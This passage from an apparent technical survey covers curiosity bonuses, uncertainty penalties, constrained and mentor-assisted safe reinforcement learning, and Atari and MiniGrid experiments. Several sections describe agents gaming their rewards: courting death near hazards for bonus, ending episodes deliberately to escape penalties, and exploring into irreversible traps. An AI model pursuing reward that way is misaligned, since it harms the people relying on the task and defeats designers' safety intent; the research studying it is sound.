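2 · E*[λu₁ + λu₂ + … + λu_H]

where E* is an average over the paths that the best policy would take. Uncertainty anywhere else does not enter the bound. A log that covers the best route well is enough, even if it contains nothing about the other routes, and the agent does not need to know in advance which route is best. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the log keeps covering the best path, four times as many recorded episodes halve the bound.

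The condition has to hold everywhere, because the agent searches for the highest penalised value and will find any place where the penalty is too small. If the penalty on the luckiest single trial were 0.1 instead of 4, that action would score 2.4 and the agent would choose it, however accurate the other 100 penalties were. A penalty that is too large does less damage because it never leaves an action overvalued, though the agent may give up a good action that it has too little data on. With neural networks, designers usually can't check the condition, and the members of an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer.

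Even a perfect uncertainty estimate protects only against errors in predicting the reward that the designer wrote down. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for parcels and loses nothing for bumping into people. After thousands of trips through a crowded hall, it can predict its parcel reward there very accurately, so u is close to zero and the penalty does nothing to keep it out of the hall. More data would shrink u further but wouldn't prevent collisions. The penalty keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places, which may incidentally prevent some harm.

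### Subtracting an exploration bonus

When an agent can count its visits, the penalty in this guarantee has the same form as the count-based curiosity bonus, and both shrink roughly as 1/√N after N visits. Jin and colleagues remark that their penalty "simply flips the sign" of the bonus other algorithms use for exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains why the sign should depend on the setting. An agent that can act gains from overrating an uncertain option, because it will try the option and collect informative data. An agent with a fixed log can't collect new data, so its overestimates remain.

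Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, turned this idea into a training method and found that it matters where the agent subtracts the bonus. Many algorithms learn by moving the estimate for a recorded action a in state s towards a target, r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. Subtracting the bonus from r has almost no effect, because the recorded actions are by definition familiar and their bonus is close to zero. The overestimates enter through the maximum, which can land on an action that the log never contains. The bonus therefore has to come off inside it:

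target = r + γ·max [Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′)]

If the agent could compute exact values for every state and action, the two versions would lead to the same policy. They differ in practice because the agent trains only on recorded actions.

A good exploration bonus may make a poor penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried RND, but its error did not separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones clearly enough on their robot-control data. They instead used the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it.

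### When bonus and penalty cancel

If the same quantity can serve as a bonus or a penalty, a designer who wants both curiosity and caution might be tempted to use it as both. The reward blend then collapses:

r = r_task + βu − λu = r_task + (β − λ)u

Only the difference between the weights matters. Weights of 10 and 9.9 train the same agent as weights of 0.1 and 0, and equal weights have the same effect as using no bonus or penalty. If b and u are different measures that tend to rise and fall together, such as RND error and ensemble disagreement, the bonus and penalty partly cancel.

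Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can prevent this. Suppose a delivery drone can take a known route, an unfamiliar one, or a gusty one where the wind makes the outcome vary from trip to trip. In the table, w = β − λ is the net weight on total uncertainty. The last column adds half the epistemic uncertainty and subtracts half the aleatoric uncertainty.

| Route | Estimated reward | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | Score with one net weight | Score with separate weights |
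|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.4w | 1.1 |
| Gusty | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 + 0.5w | 0.95 |

No value of w makes the drone choose the unfamiliar route, which beats the known route only if w is above 0.25 and the gusty route only if w is below −3. The drone takes the gusty route when w is above −0.4 and the known route when w is below −0.4. With separate weights, it takes the unfamiliar route. After enough trips, that route's epistemic uncertainty disappears, and if its estimated reward is still 0.9, the drone goes back to the known route.

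The result depends on the numbers. If the unfamiliar route had an uncertainty of 0.7, the drone would choose it for any w above 1.5. But a single weight can only favour uncertainty or avoid it, and the designer wants the drone to seek uncertainty that comes from ignorance and avoid uncertainty that comes from wind. The planner of Vlastelica and colleagues uses separate weights for this reason.

Now suppose that the unfamiliar route hides a tunnel in which the drone would get stuck for good. Separate weights do not help, because the drone's ignorance of the tunnel is epistemic uncertainty, which earns a bonus. Even a partial warning can raise the route's score. If some members of the ensemble predict a trap, the estimated reward might fall to 0.8 while their disagreement raises the epistemic uncertainty to 0.8, and the score rises from 1.1 to 1.2. Penalising epistemic uncertainty instead would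 lower the route's original estimate by 0.2, to 0.7. The drone would then avoid the route, but it would also avoid an equally unfamiliar one with no trap. The split distinguishes what the drone can learn from what it can't, but it doesn't account for the drone getting stuck for good while learning about the trap.

### Keeping curiosity and caution apart

One remedy is to take caution out of the sum and make it a constraint. The designer defines a separate cost c for harm and has the agent maximise

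r_task + β·u subject to ĉ + κ·u_c ≤ d

Here ĉ is the predicted cost, u_c is the uncertainty of that prediction, κ sets how pessimistic the agent is about it, and d is the permitted limit. Suppose d = 0.1 and κ = 1. If the unfamiliar route has a predicted cost of 0.02 with an uncertainty of 0.3, its pessimistic cost is 0.32 and the drone may not take it. Even a large bonus cannot cancel the uncertainty, because the bonus does not count towards the limit. If observations from nearby reduce the uncertainty to 0.05, the pessimistic cost falls to 0.07 and the bonus can lead the drone to take the route.

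The constraint only works if the agent can learn about danger without entering it. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out what this requires and combined a constraint with separate phases. Their agent first enlarges the area that it can certify as safe, and then optimises reward inside that area. It starts in states that the designer knows to be safe and measures a safety value wherever it goes. A new state s counts as safe if some certified state s′ satisfies

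l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h

where l(s′) is a pessimistic estimate of safety at s′, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, d(s,s′) is the distance between the states, and h is the minimum safety allowed. If l(s′) = 0.6, h = 0 and L = 0.2 per metre, the agent can certify ground up to 3 metres away. It must also be able to reach the new state and return from it, which keeps it out of safe spots with no safe exit.

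Wachi and Sui proved that under these conditions, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and ends with a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes that moves have predictable results and that safety changes smoothly. The rule therefore suits a rover on a slope that steepens gradually, but near a sudden cliff edge it could wrongly certify a point past the edge as safe. Wachi and Sui tested the rule in simulation on terrain data from Mars.

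The designer can also train two policies, one that explores with a bonus and one that acts cautiously using the data the first collects. The bonus and the penalty can't cancel out because they apply to different policies. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) analyses a simple version in which an agent can investigate one project while earning from another. A long-lived agent of this kind eventually settles on the best project. In the usual setting, where an agent learns only about the project it is working on, an impatient agent with one good project may never find out that another is better.

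A constraint or a safety phase can keep the drone out of the hidden tunnel from the start, provided that the cost signal covers getting stuck and the surroundings give some warning. Separate policies protect only the drone that performs the task, while the exploring drone still flies into the tunnel. That is acceptable if the explorer runs in a simulator or is cheap to replace. With a separate safety phase, the agent also spends time certifying the safety of places that may turn out to hold no reward.

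### When a fixed penalty can replace a constraint

Designers often deduct a fixed penalty p from the reward for each failure because this is simpler than constrained training. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that this can work perfectly when the designer wants no failures. Their result is about a penalty for failure, not uncertainty, so it describes what an agent does once it has learned where the failures are.

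The proof relies on a point of no return, such as the moment when a car on ice can no longer avoid a crash. It assumes that moves have predictable results and that, once past this point, the agent fails within at most T steps. Then there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is possible and earns as much as any safe policy can. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the threshold simplifies to

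p* = [(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γᵀ

The bracketed term is an upper bound on what the agent could gain by going past the point of no return. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, since the penalty may arrive T steps later. At γ = 0.9 and T = 10, a penalty of 23 is enough. At T = 50 the formula gives about 2,150, and for a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.5 and T = 10 it gives about 4,100. In theory a larger penalty is never worse, but Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can make an agent explore poorly during training.

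The equivalence no longer holds when the designer permits some risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay put, which earns nothing, or take a risky action that pays a reward and then causes a failure. With γ = 0.1, always taking the risky action gives a discounted risk of 0.1. If the designer permits a risk of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action with a probability of 10%. No fixed penalty p reliably produces this policy. The agent always takes the risk if p is below 10 and never does if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 100% earns the same total, so the agent may learn the best policy or one that always fails.

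*ReLOAD* (2023), a method for training under constraints, calls the general problem the "scalarization fallacy". A single summed reward always has a best policy that never randomises, but the best policy under a risk limit may have to randomise, unless the limit is so extreme, such as zero, that one term dominates. This does not contradict a result in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that each efficient trade-off between several rewards in the same environment can be recovered with some set of weights. At p = 10, the 10% policy is one of the best policies, but all the others are equally good. Adjusting the weight during training does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that a method that solves the weighted problem again after each adjustment will often get a policy that never randomises.

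Two recent experiments show problems with fixed penalty weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 1 for stepping on lava. When the penalty was part of the reward, even the smallest weight reduced lava visits almost to their minimum, so raising it further made little difference. A weight that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compared a penalty with a strict comfort requirement in heating and cooling control. The best weight on the training buildings scored 0.2% better than the strict requirement there, but 3.9% worse on 48 other buildings, because the cost of keeping people comfortable varies with the building and the climate. A weight is safe to reuse only if it is well above that cost in every building, and the penalty then behaves like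 the strict requirement.

### An agent that tries everything

Each of these remedies needs a source of safety outside the agent's own trial and error, such as a safe starting area or a simulator. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens to an agent that has no such source but still explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts as well as possible.

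Their standard is called strong asymptotic optimality. Let V*(h) be the best value that any policy could achieve after the history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap must vanish with probability 1:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

The comparison starts from the agent's current position, not from where it might have been. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if it does as well as possible in the pit. The standard is lenient in this respect, which makes the result more striking.

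The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Then, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction, and compare this with a psychiatric hospital taking away patients' pens. A similar theorem covers agents that need to be optimal only on average over time.

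The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out a large reward from an action it has given up. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge n times and intends never to jump again. Its evidence also fits a second world that matches the real one so far, but in which jump n + 1 leads to maximal reward for ever. An agent that has to become optimal in every computable world must therefore jump again, and the same argument applies after every later jump. So the agent tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero.

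The theorem covers any method that explores this thoroughly, with or without a curiosity bonus. An agent whose bonus fades, or whose uncertainty penalty stops it from trying something again, can fall outside the theorem, but it then loses the guarantee of optimality. If destruction stays possible and there is no heaven, no choice of β and λ can provide both that guarantee and lasting safety.

One objection is that the standard is too strict. An agent doesn't need to perform well in a world where jumping off a ledge leads to paradise, and an agent with sensible beliefs would treat that world as very unlikely. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, and show that an agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can reasonably stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% prior chance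 that the time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and trying again is no longer worthwhile. But how much such an agent explores, and how safely, depends entirely on its prior, so the problem of choosing a good prior remains.

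The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction could come later than anyone cares about. And in much useful exploration, the agent is uncertain about reward but confident that it will avoid harm. A diner who orders a new dish doesn't know whether it will taste good but is quite sure that it isn't poisonous. The pessimistic cost constraint above allows this kind of exploration, but it requires prior knowledge about danger, which the agent in the theorem does not have.

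*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent with this kind of optimality, which eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of optimal in every environment in a class. The argument about the second world still applies to this agent if heaven would raise its current value by more than ε.

### Letting a mentor explore

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the dilemma to a single choice. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. It can't ignore either action, but it can't safely test either one. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor for help.

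Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human or a program that the designer trusts. The chance that it does so at a given step depends on how much information it expects to gain about the world and the mentor's behaviour. Because this information is finite, the chance falls to zero. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor is. When it acts alone, however, it only maximises expected reward, and a wrong generalisation could still lead it into a trap.

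In 2020 they tested Mentee on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that subtracted 30 from the reward at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves and fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

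The guarantees for Mentee hold only in the limit. Plaut and colleagues have since proved a bound for a finite number of steps, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. As the number of steps T grows, its average loss per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The key assumption is that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. For states described by n numbers, the bound on total loss grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), so the bound on average loss shrinks very slowly when n is large. With n = 10, halving that bound takes about four million times as many steps.

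### Pessimism about events that have never happened

Mentee explores safely but isn't cautious when it acts alone. In a companion paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that is cautious when acting alone too. It ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models. It calls on a mentor when the mentor's policy might do much better than this worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero. This agent also eventually earns at least as much as its mentor and needs the mentor less and less.

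Cohen and Hutter proved that, if the agent's models cover a large enough share of its belief, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof reverses the argument that an optimal explorer has to act as if the next untried step might lead to heaven. With the same evidence, their pessimistic agent acts as if that step might lead to ruin. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible second world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Evidence so far cannot distinguish the two worlds, so the second keeps a fixed fraction of the real one's probability. If the agent's set of models includes this second world, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

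The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − q) / (c·w)

where q is the share of belief that the models cover, w is the prior probability of the true world, and c is the prior probability of the ruined world as a fraction of w. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, keeping this risk below 1% takes q = 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest a period of mentor-led actions at the start, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

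Unlike the basic guarantee, this result covers harms that the reward leaves out. The designer doesn't need to describe them, as long as they have never happened and a program could in principle recognise them within the computing limits of the agent's models. Harms that have already happened aren't covered, so if the delivery robot's mentor has ever bumped into someone, the theorem no longer prevents the robot from doing the same. The agent is equally reluctant to cause good things for the first time, so it depends on its mentor for anything new. It also needs far too much computation to run except with very simple sets of models, although Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

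## Simulation experiments with curiosity bonuses

Most experiments with curiosity bonuses use video games, where the score is the task reward and an agent can die millions of times without real-world harm. The best-known studies report scores and the number of places visited but not deaths, so they are much better tests of whether the bonus helps exploration than of whether it is safe.

### Montezuma's Revenge

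Curiosity bonuses had their most striking success in the game Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues trained agents with and without the RND bonus, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Most runs lasted about 2 billion game frames, and each result is an average over three to ten runs. The best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

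The table gives average final scores on six games with sparse rewards. The dynamics bonus pays for errors in predicting the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | Dynamics bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
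| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three of the games and little or none in the other three. In Pitfall!, no agent found any positive reward.

The agents kept separate value estimates for the two rewards. A return is a sum, so one part of the network can estimate the future task reward, another can estimate the future bonus, and the agent adds them:

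V = V_task + V_curiosity

Each estimate can then have its own discount factor and its own rule for what happens at "game over". Burda and colleagues stopped the task total at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately end the game and repeat. They let the curiosity total continue into the next game. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, compared with less than 1% at 0.99. Raising the curiosity discount factor as well made scores worse. When both totals stopped at game over, two estimates did no better than one, so the benefit comes from treating the two rewards differently.

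Averages over a few runs are unreliable in this game. Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new runs and got results very different from the average of their earlier five. They suggest that much of the final score depends on a few early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room by the left or the right.

The RND agents rarely saved keys for later use. The first level has six doors and four keys, each of which works only once, and the agent needs two keys for the final pair of doors. It therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps with local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that span much of a game.

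### Why some curious agents court death and others avoid it

Besides jumping over skulls, as described earlier, the RND agents moved in and out between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They behaved similarly in Pitfall! Danger might attract them because it can raise the bonus. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge and labelled its peaks. Four came when the agent lost a life and eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

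In another experiment from the same year, agents trained on a prediction-error bonus alone tended to stay alive. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested such agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, mostly with three runs each. The agents received no signal that a game had ended, yet the two main versions of the bonus led to higher scores than random play in 70% and 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues write that such an agent treats death as something "to be avoided only if it is boring". In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the remaining bricks form increasingly unusual patterns as the game goes on. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well, so the bonus falls.

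How the designer treats the end of an episode has a large effect on this choice. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can stay near a hazard, which pays a bonus of 0.1 per step but has a 5% chance per step of ending the game. It can instead stay in a safe place that pays 0.02 per step. For simplicity, assume that neither bonus fades. The safe place is worth 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the bonus total stops at game over, the hazard is worth

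0.1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 1.7

and the agent stays safe. If the total continues, death costs only the time it takes to get back. With 20 boring steps between the restart and the hazard, the hazard is worth about 5.3, so the agent chooses it. If the way back takes more than about 164 steps, the agent prefers safety again.

The difference between the two experiments may have more to do with what happens after the agent dies than with the rule for episode endings. That rule can't explain the difference by itself, because both experiments let the curiosity total continue after game over. In Breakout, losing the last life sends the agent back to a familiar wall. In Montezuma's Revenge, losing a single life did not end the episode, so a failed jump over a skull may have had little consequence. The RND agents also had a task reward that stopped at game over, which gave them a reason to survive,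 but it did not keep them away from the hazards. These explanations fit the results, but neither experiment tested them separately, and the two used different bonuses.

Stopping the bonus at game over would make agents more cautious, but the smaller number of rooms found under that rule suggests they would also explore less. The rule discourages only harm that ends the episode. A robot that scratches a wall and drives on would lose no future bonus. If the reward blend includes a large penalty, the rule can also encourage accidents. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent whose rewards are negative will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. If λ·u exceeds the task reward plus the bonus on most steps, the agent can stop its losses by having a fatal accident.

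Neither experiment counted deaths, so it is unclear how often agents died in the skull games or how much safer the curiosity-only agents were than ordinary ones. The large-scale study recorded episode length, but this is a poor substitute for counting deaths. In Pong, the agents kept the ball in play, so episodes grew longer while scores levelled off. A better test would compare lives lost per thousand steps, both during training and at the end, for agents that reach similar scores with and without a bonus.

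### A television in a maze

The large-scale study also tested the noisy-TV problem experimentally. Agents in a nine-room maze received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on task reward alone never found the goal, while those with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough.

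The same problem can arise without a television. The Atari games in the RND experiments used sticky actions, so the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents with the dynamics bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict with certainty whether the next step would take them across the boundary, so the prediction error stayed high. This may explain why they scored 400, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus.

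Random network distillation (RND) resists that kind of noise but not every kind. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested several bonuses in another maze with a noisy television. Only one did better than PPO with no bonus, and the margin was small (0.9 against 0.85). It combined RND with a memory that reduces the bonus for watching the television.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error. The bonus is the average error of an earlier version of the agent's predictor minus the error of the current version. On a random screen, both errors settle at the same level, so the bonus falls to zero, while a new room continues to earn a bonus as long as the agent's predictions there improve. In mazes and Atari games, agents using the existing bonuses performed worse when noise was added, while agents rewarded for learning progress did well with and without noise.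 This supports the theoretical argument that a bonus should track what the agent can still learn, although the method's own designers ran the tests.

### Do the gains carry over to other games?

Researchers often tuned bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, then reported results on a handful of similar games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether such bonuses help more generally. They added each of four bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained the agents for 200 million frames per game on 60 Atari games. Two bonuses were pseudo-counts based on different predictors, and one was RND. The fourth was the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which measures prediction error only on features that help identify the agent's action, so it should ignore things the agent can't affect.

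The main comparison was with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes picks one at random. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames.

On Montezuma's Revenge, averaged over five runs, RND and both pseudo-counts reached close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. ICM gained much less. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard because of their sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better. On easier games, RND and ICM matched but never beat ε-greedy, and one of the pseudo-counts usually did worse. Over all 60 games, the bonuses lowered scores about as much as they raised them. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the full set.

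Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. One was that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents too curious for easier games. They retuned RND and a pseudo-count on five other games, but neither improved on easy games outside those five. The test was weaker for RND because the second search led to the same bonus weight as the first, 0.00005, which was also the lowest value tried in the second search. An even lower weight might have done less harm.

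Too little training was the other possible explanation for the bonuses' poor results. With training extended to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge improved. Taïga and colleagues suggest that a bonus can collapse after long training, leaving an agent that no longer explores much.

The comparison keeps the learning algorithm fixed to isolate the effect of the bonus, but this leaves out other parts of the original RND system, such as its separate value estimates. Rainbow may also make a bonus less useful because it already replays rare, important experiences more often. Taïga and colleagues think stronger learning algorithms, rather than better bonuses, explain much of the progress on hard games.

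### EIPO: adjusting the weight during training

If a bonus helps in some games and hurts in others, the designer needs a different weight for each game, and perhaps for each stage of training. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which sets the weight automatically. Unlike potential-based conversion, which changes the form of the bonus, EIPO changes only its weight.

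EIPO requires the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, which ignores the bonus, to estimate it. Training repeats three steps:

1. The curious policy plays, and the task-only policy learns from the resulting data. It can therefore benefit from rewards that curiosity has uncovered.
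2. When progress stalls, the task-only policy plays, and the curious policy trains on (1 + α)·r_task + b, where b is the bonus and α sets the extra weight on the task.
3. When progress stalls again, EIPO compares the task reward J_task that the two policies earn and updates α ← α − η·[J_task(curious) − J_task(task-only)], where η is a small step size.

If the curious policy earns less task reward, the bracket is negative and α rises, which reduces the weight of the bonus. The opposite happens if it earns more. Training starts at α = 0.5, so the bonus initially has 1/1.5, or 67%, of the weight of the task reward. At α = 4, it would have 20%. The two policies have to stay similar because each learns from data that the other collected.

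Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places in every episode. Over five runs, the dots distracted agents with a fixed RND bonus, and these agents did worse than agents with no bonus. EIPO did best. Its α fell for about the first half-million steps, which encouraged exploration, and rose once the agent had found the goal and begun to collect the reward.

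They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs for each method and game. Most runs lasted about 49 million frames. They compared two methods by estimating the probability that a run of one beats a run of the other on the same game, averaged over all games. PPO with a fixed RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating PPO with no bonus (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). The fixed bonus therefore showed no overall advantage, which supports the finding of Taïga and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating PPO with no bonus (interval 0.62 to 0.67).

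The average scores on a few games show where the difference comes from.

| Game | No bonus | Fixed RND bonus | EIPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| Battle Zone | 83,826 | 47,128 | 87,478 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 137,036 |

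EIPO kept the gains from curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture and avoided the losses in James Bond and Battle Zone. It did not keep the gain in Gopher, and it scored below both alternatives in Crazy Climber. The scores for Montezuma's Revenge are far below those in the original RND study, which trained for about 20 times as many frames, so the size of any benefit depends heavily on the length of training.

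Part of EIPO's advantage comes from rescaling the task reward, which also helped a fixed RND bonus slightly. EIPO still beat the rescaled version, and it won 59% of the time against a version whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, reducing the bonus's relative weight as a fading schedule would, but in some it fell. In Carnival, the score jumped late in training as α fell and the bonus regained weight. Chen and colleagues also tried five fixed weights per game on a smaller set of games, and none consistently improved RND.

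EIPO's results were less consistent when ICM supplied the bonus. In Kaboom!, the screen rapidly flashes bright colours when the agent dies. These flashes are hard to predict, so ICM gives the agent a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss of score but did not eliminate it. EIPO also still did badly in the driving game Enduro. Chen and colleagues blame its inability to switch the bonus off completely, since the bonus keeps some weight however large α becomes.

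EIPO can correct a bonus for dying only if deaths reduce the task reward, as they do in Kaboom! Like potential-based shaping, it does nothing about harms that the task reward leaves out.

### Comparisons since 2025

In recent comparisons, the best bonus depended on the environment. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with sparse rewards. They tuned the bonus weights and measured the task return, how many observations and positions the agent covered, how varied its actions were, and how soon it found the reward. A visit-count bonus explored best when the agent received a compact description of the grid. It did much worse when the agent received images instead, mostly because the agent had trouble learning a useful representation of them. A policy-entropy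 bonus was less affected by the change and explored more reliably, though not always optimally.

The fourth method, DIAYN, rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer could tell apart, but it did not improve exploration. The set of skills was difficult to learn, and two skills can be easy to tell apart even if neither takes the agent anywhere new. Varied behaviour is therefore not reliable evidence of exploration.

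The ranking of bonuses also changes between benchmarks. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM consistently beat RND and ensemble disagreement on MiniGrid tasks in which the agent needs a key to open a door. In the Atari comparison by Taïga and colleagues, ICM was the weakest of the four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Earlier experiments reviewed by Kayal and colleagues suggest one reason. Bonuses that restart with each episode tend to work better when every episode has a new layout, while bonuses that accumulate over all of training tend to work better when episodes have a lot in common.

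Information gain has also done well in recent tests. Caron and colleagues combined it with planning in a learned model, and their method substantially outperformed the methods they compared it with on sparse-reward and pure-exploration tasks. Both the planner and the bonus contribute to that result, so it doesn't show that information gain would do equally well in an ordinary learning algorithm.

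It is difficult to separate the effect of a bonus from that of the learning algorithm. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives every method the same learning algorithm and averages over five runs, as Taïga and colleagues did for Montezuma's Revenge. One rival method originally trains inside a learned model, so the paper replaces this with ordinary training on the same kind of bonus. The change makes the bonuses easier to compare, but a low score for the altered method would not be evidence against the original.

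Like the Atari results, these comparisons show that a bonus that works well in one setting can work poorly in another, but they don't repeat the test of whether bonuses beat simple random exploration across dozens of varied games. They also provide little evidence about safety. None of the five measures that Kayal and colleagues used would distinguish an agent that explored a whole grid without accidents from one that explored it with repeated accidents, unless the accidents ended the episode or reduced the agent's reward.

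## Simulation experiments with uncertainty penalties

An uncertainty penalty can raise an agent's task return without making it safer. Keeping the agent away from errors in its learned model improves its return in the real environment, even in a task where nothing could go badly wrong. An experiment therefore has to count harmful events to show that a penalty reduces harm. The offline experiments below measure only task return, while the main online experiment also measures violations.

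### Training inside a learned model

MOPO, the offline method of Yu and colleagues, trains an ensemble on recorded data to predict the next state and reward. The agent then takes a few imagined steps from a recorded state, and a randomly chosen member of the ensemble generates each new state. The agent's reward for each imagined step is the predicted reward minus the predicted-noise penalty described earlier. The agent learns from both recorded and imagined steps, so it can try actions missing from the data, but it gains little from those whose outcomes the model can't predict well.

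Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated robots, using three walking or running robots and four kinds of log for each. The "random" logs came from a policy that acted at random, the "medium" logs from a half-trained policy, and the "mixed" logs from a policy's whole training history. Most "medium-expert" logs combined an expert's data with a weaker policy's. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The closest comparison is with MBPO, which MOPO extends by adding the penalty.

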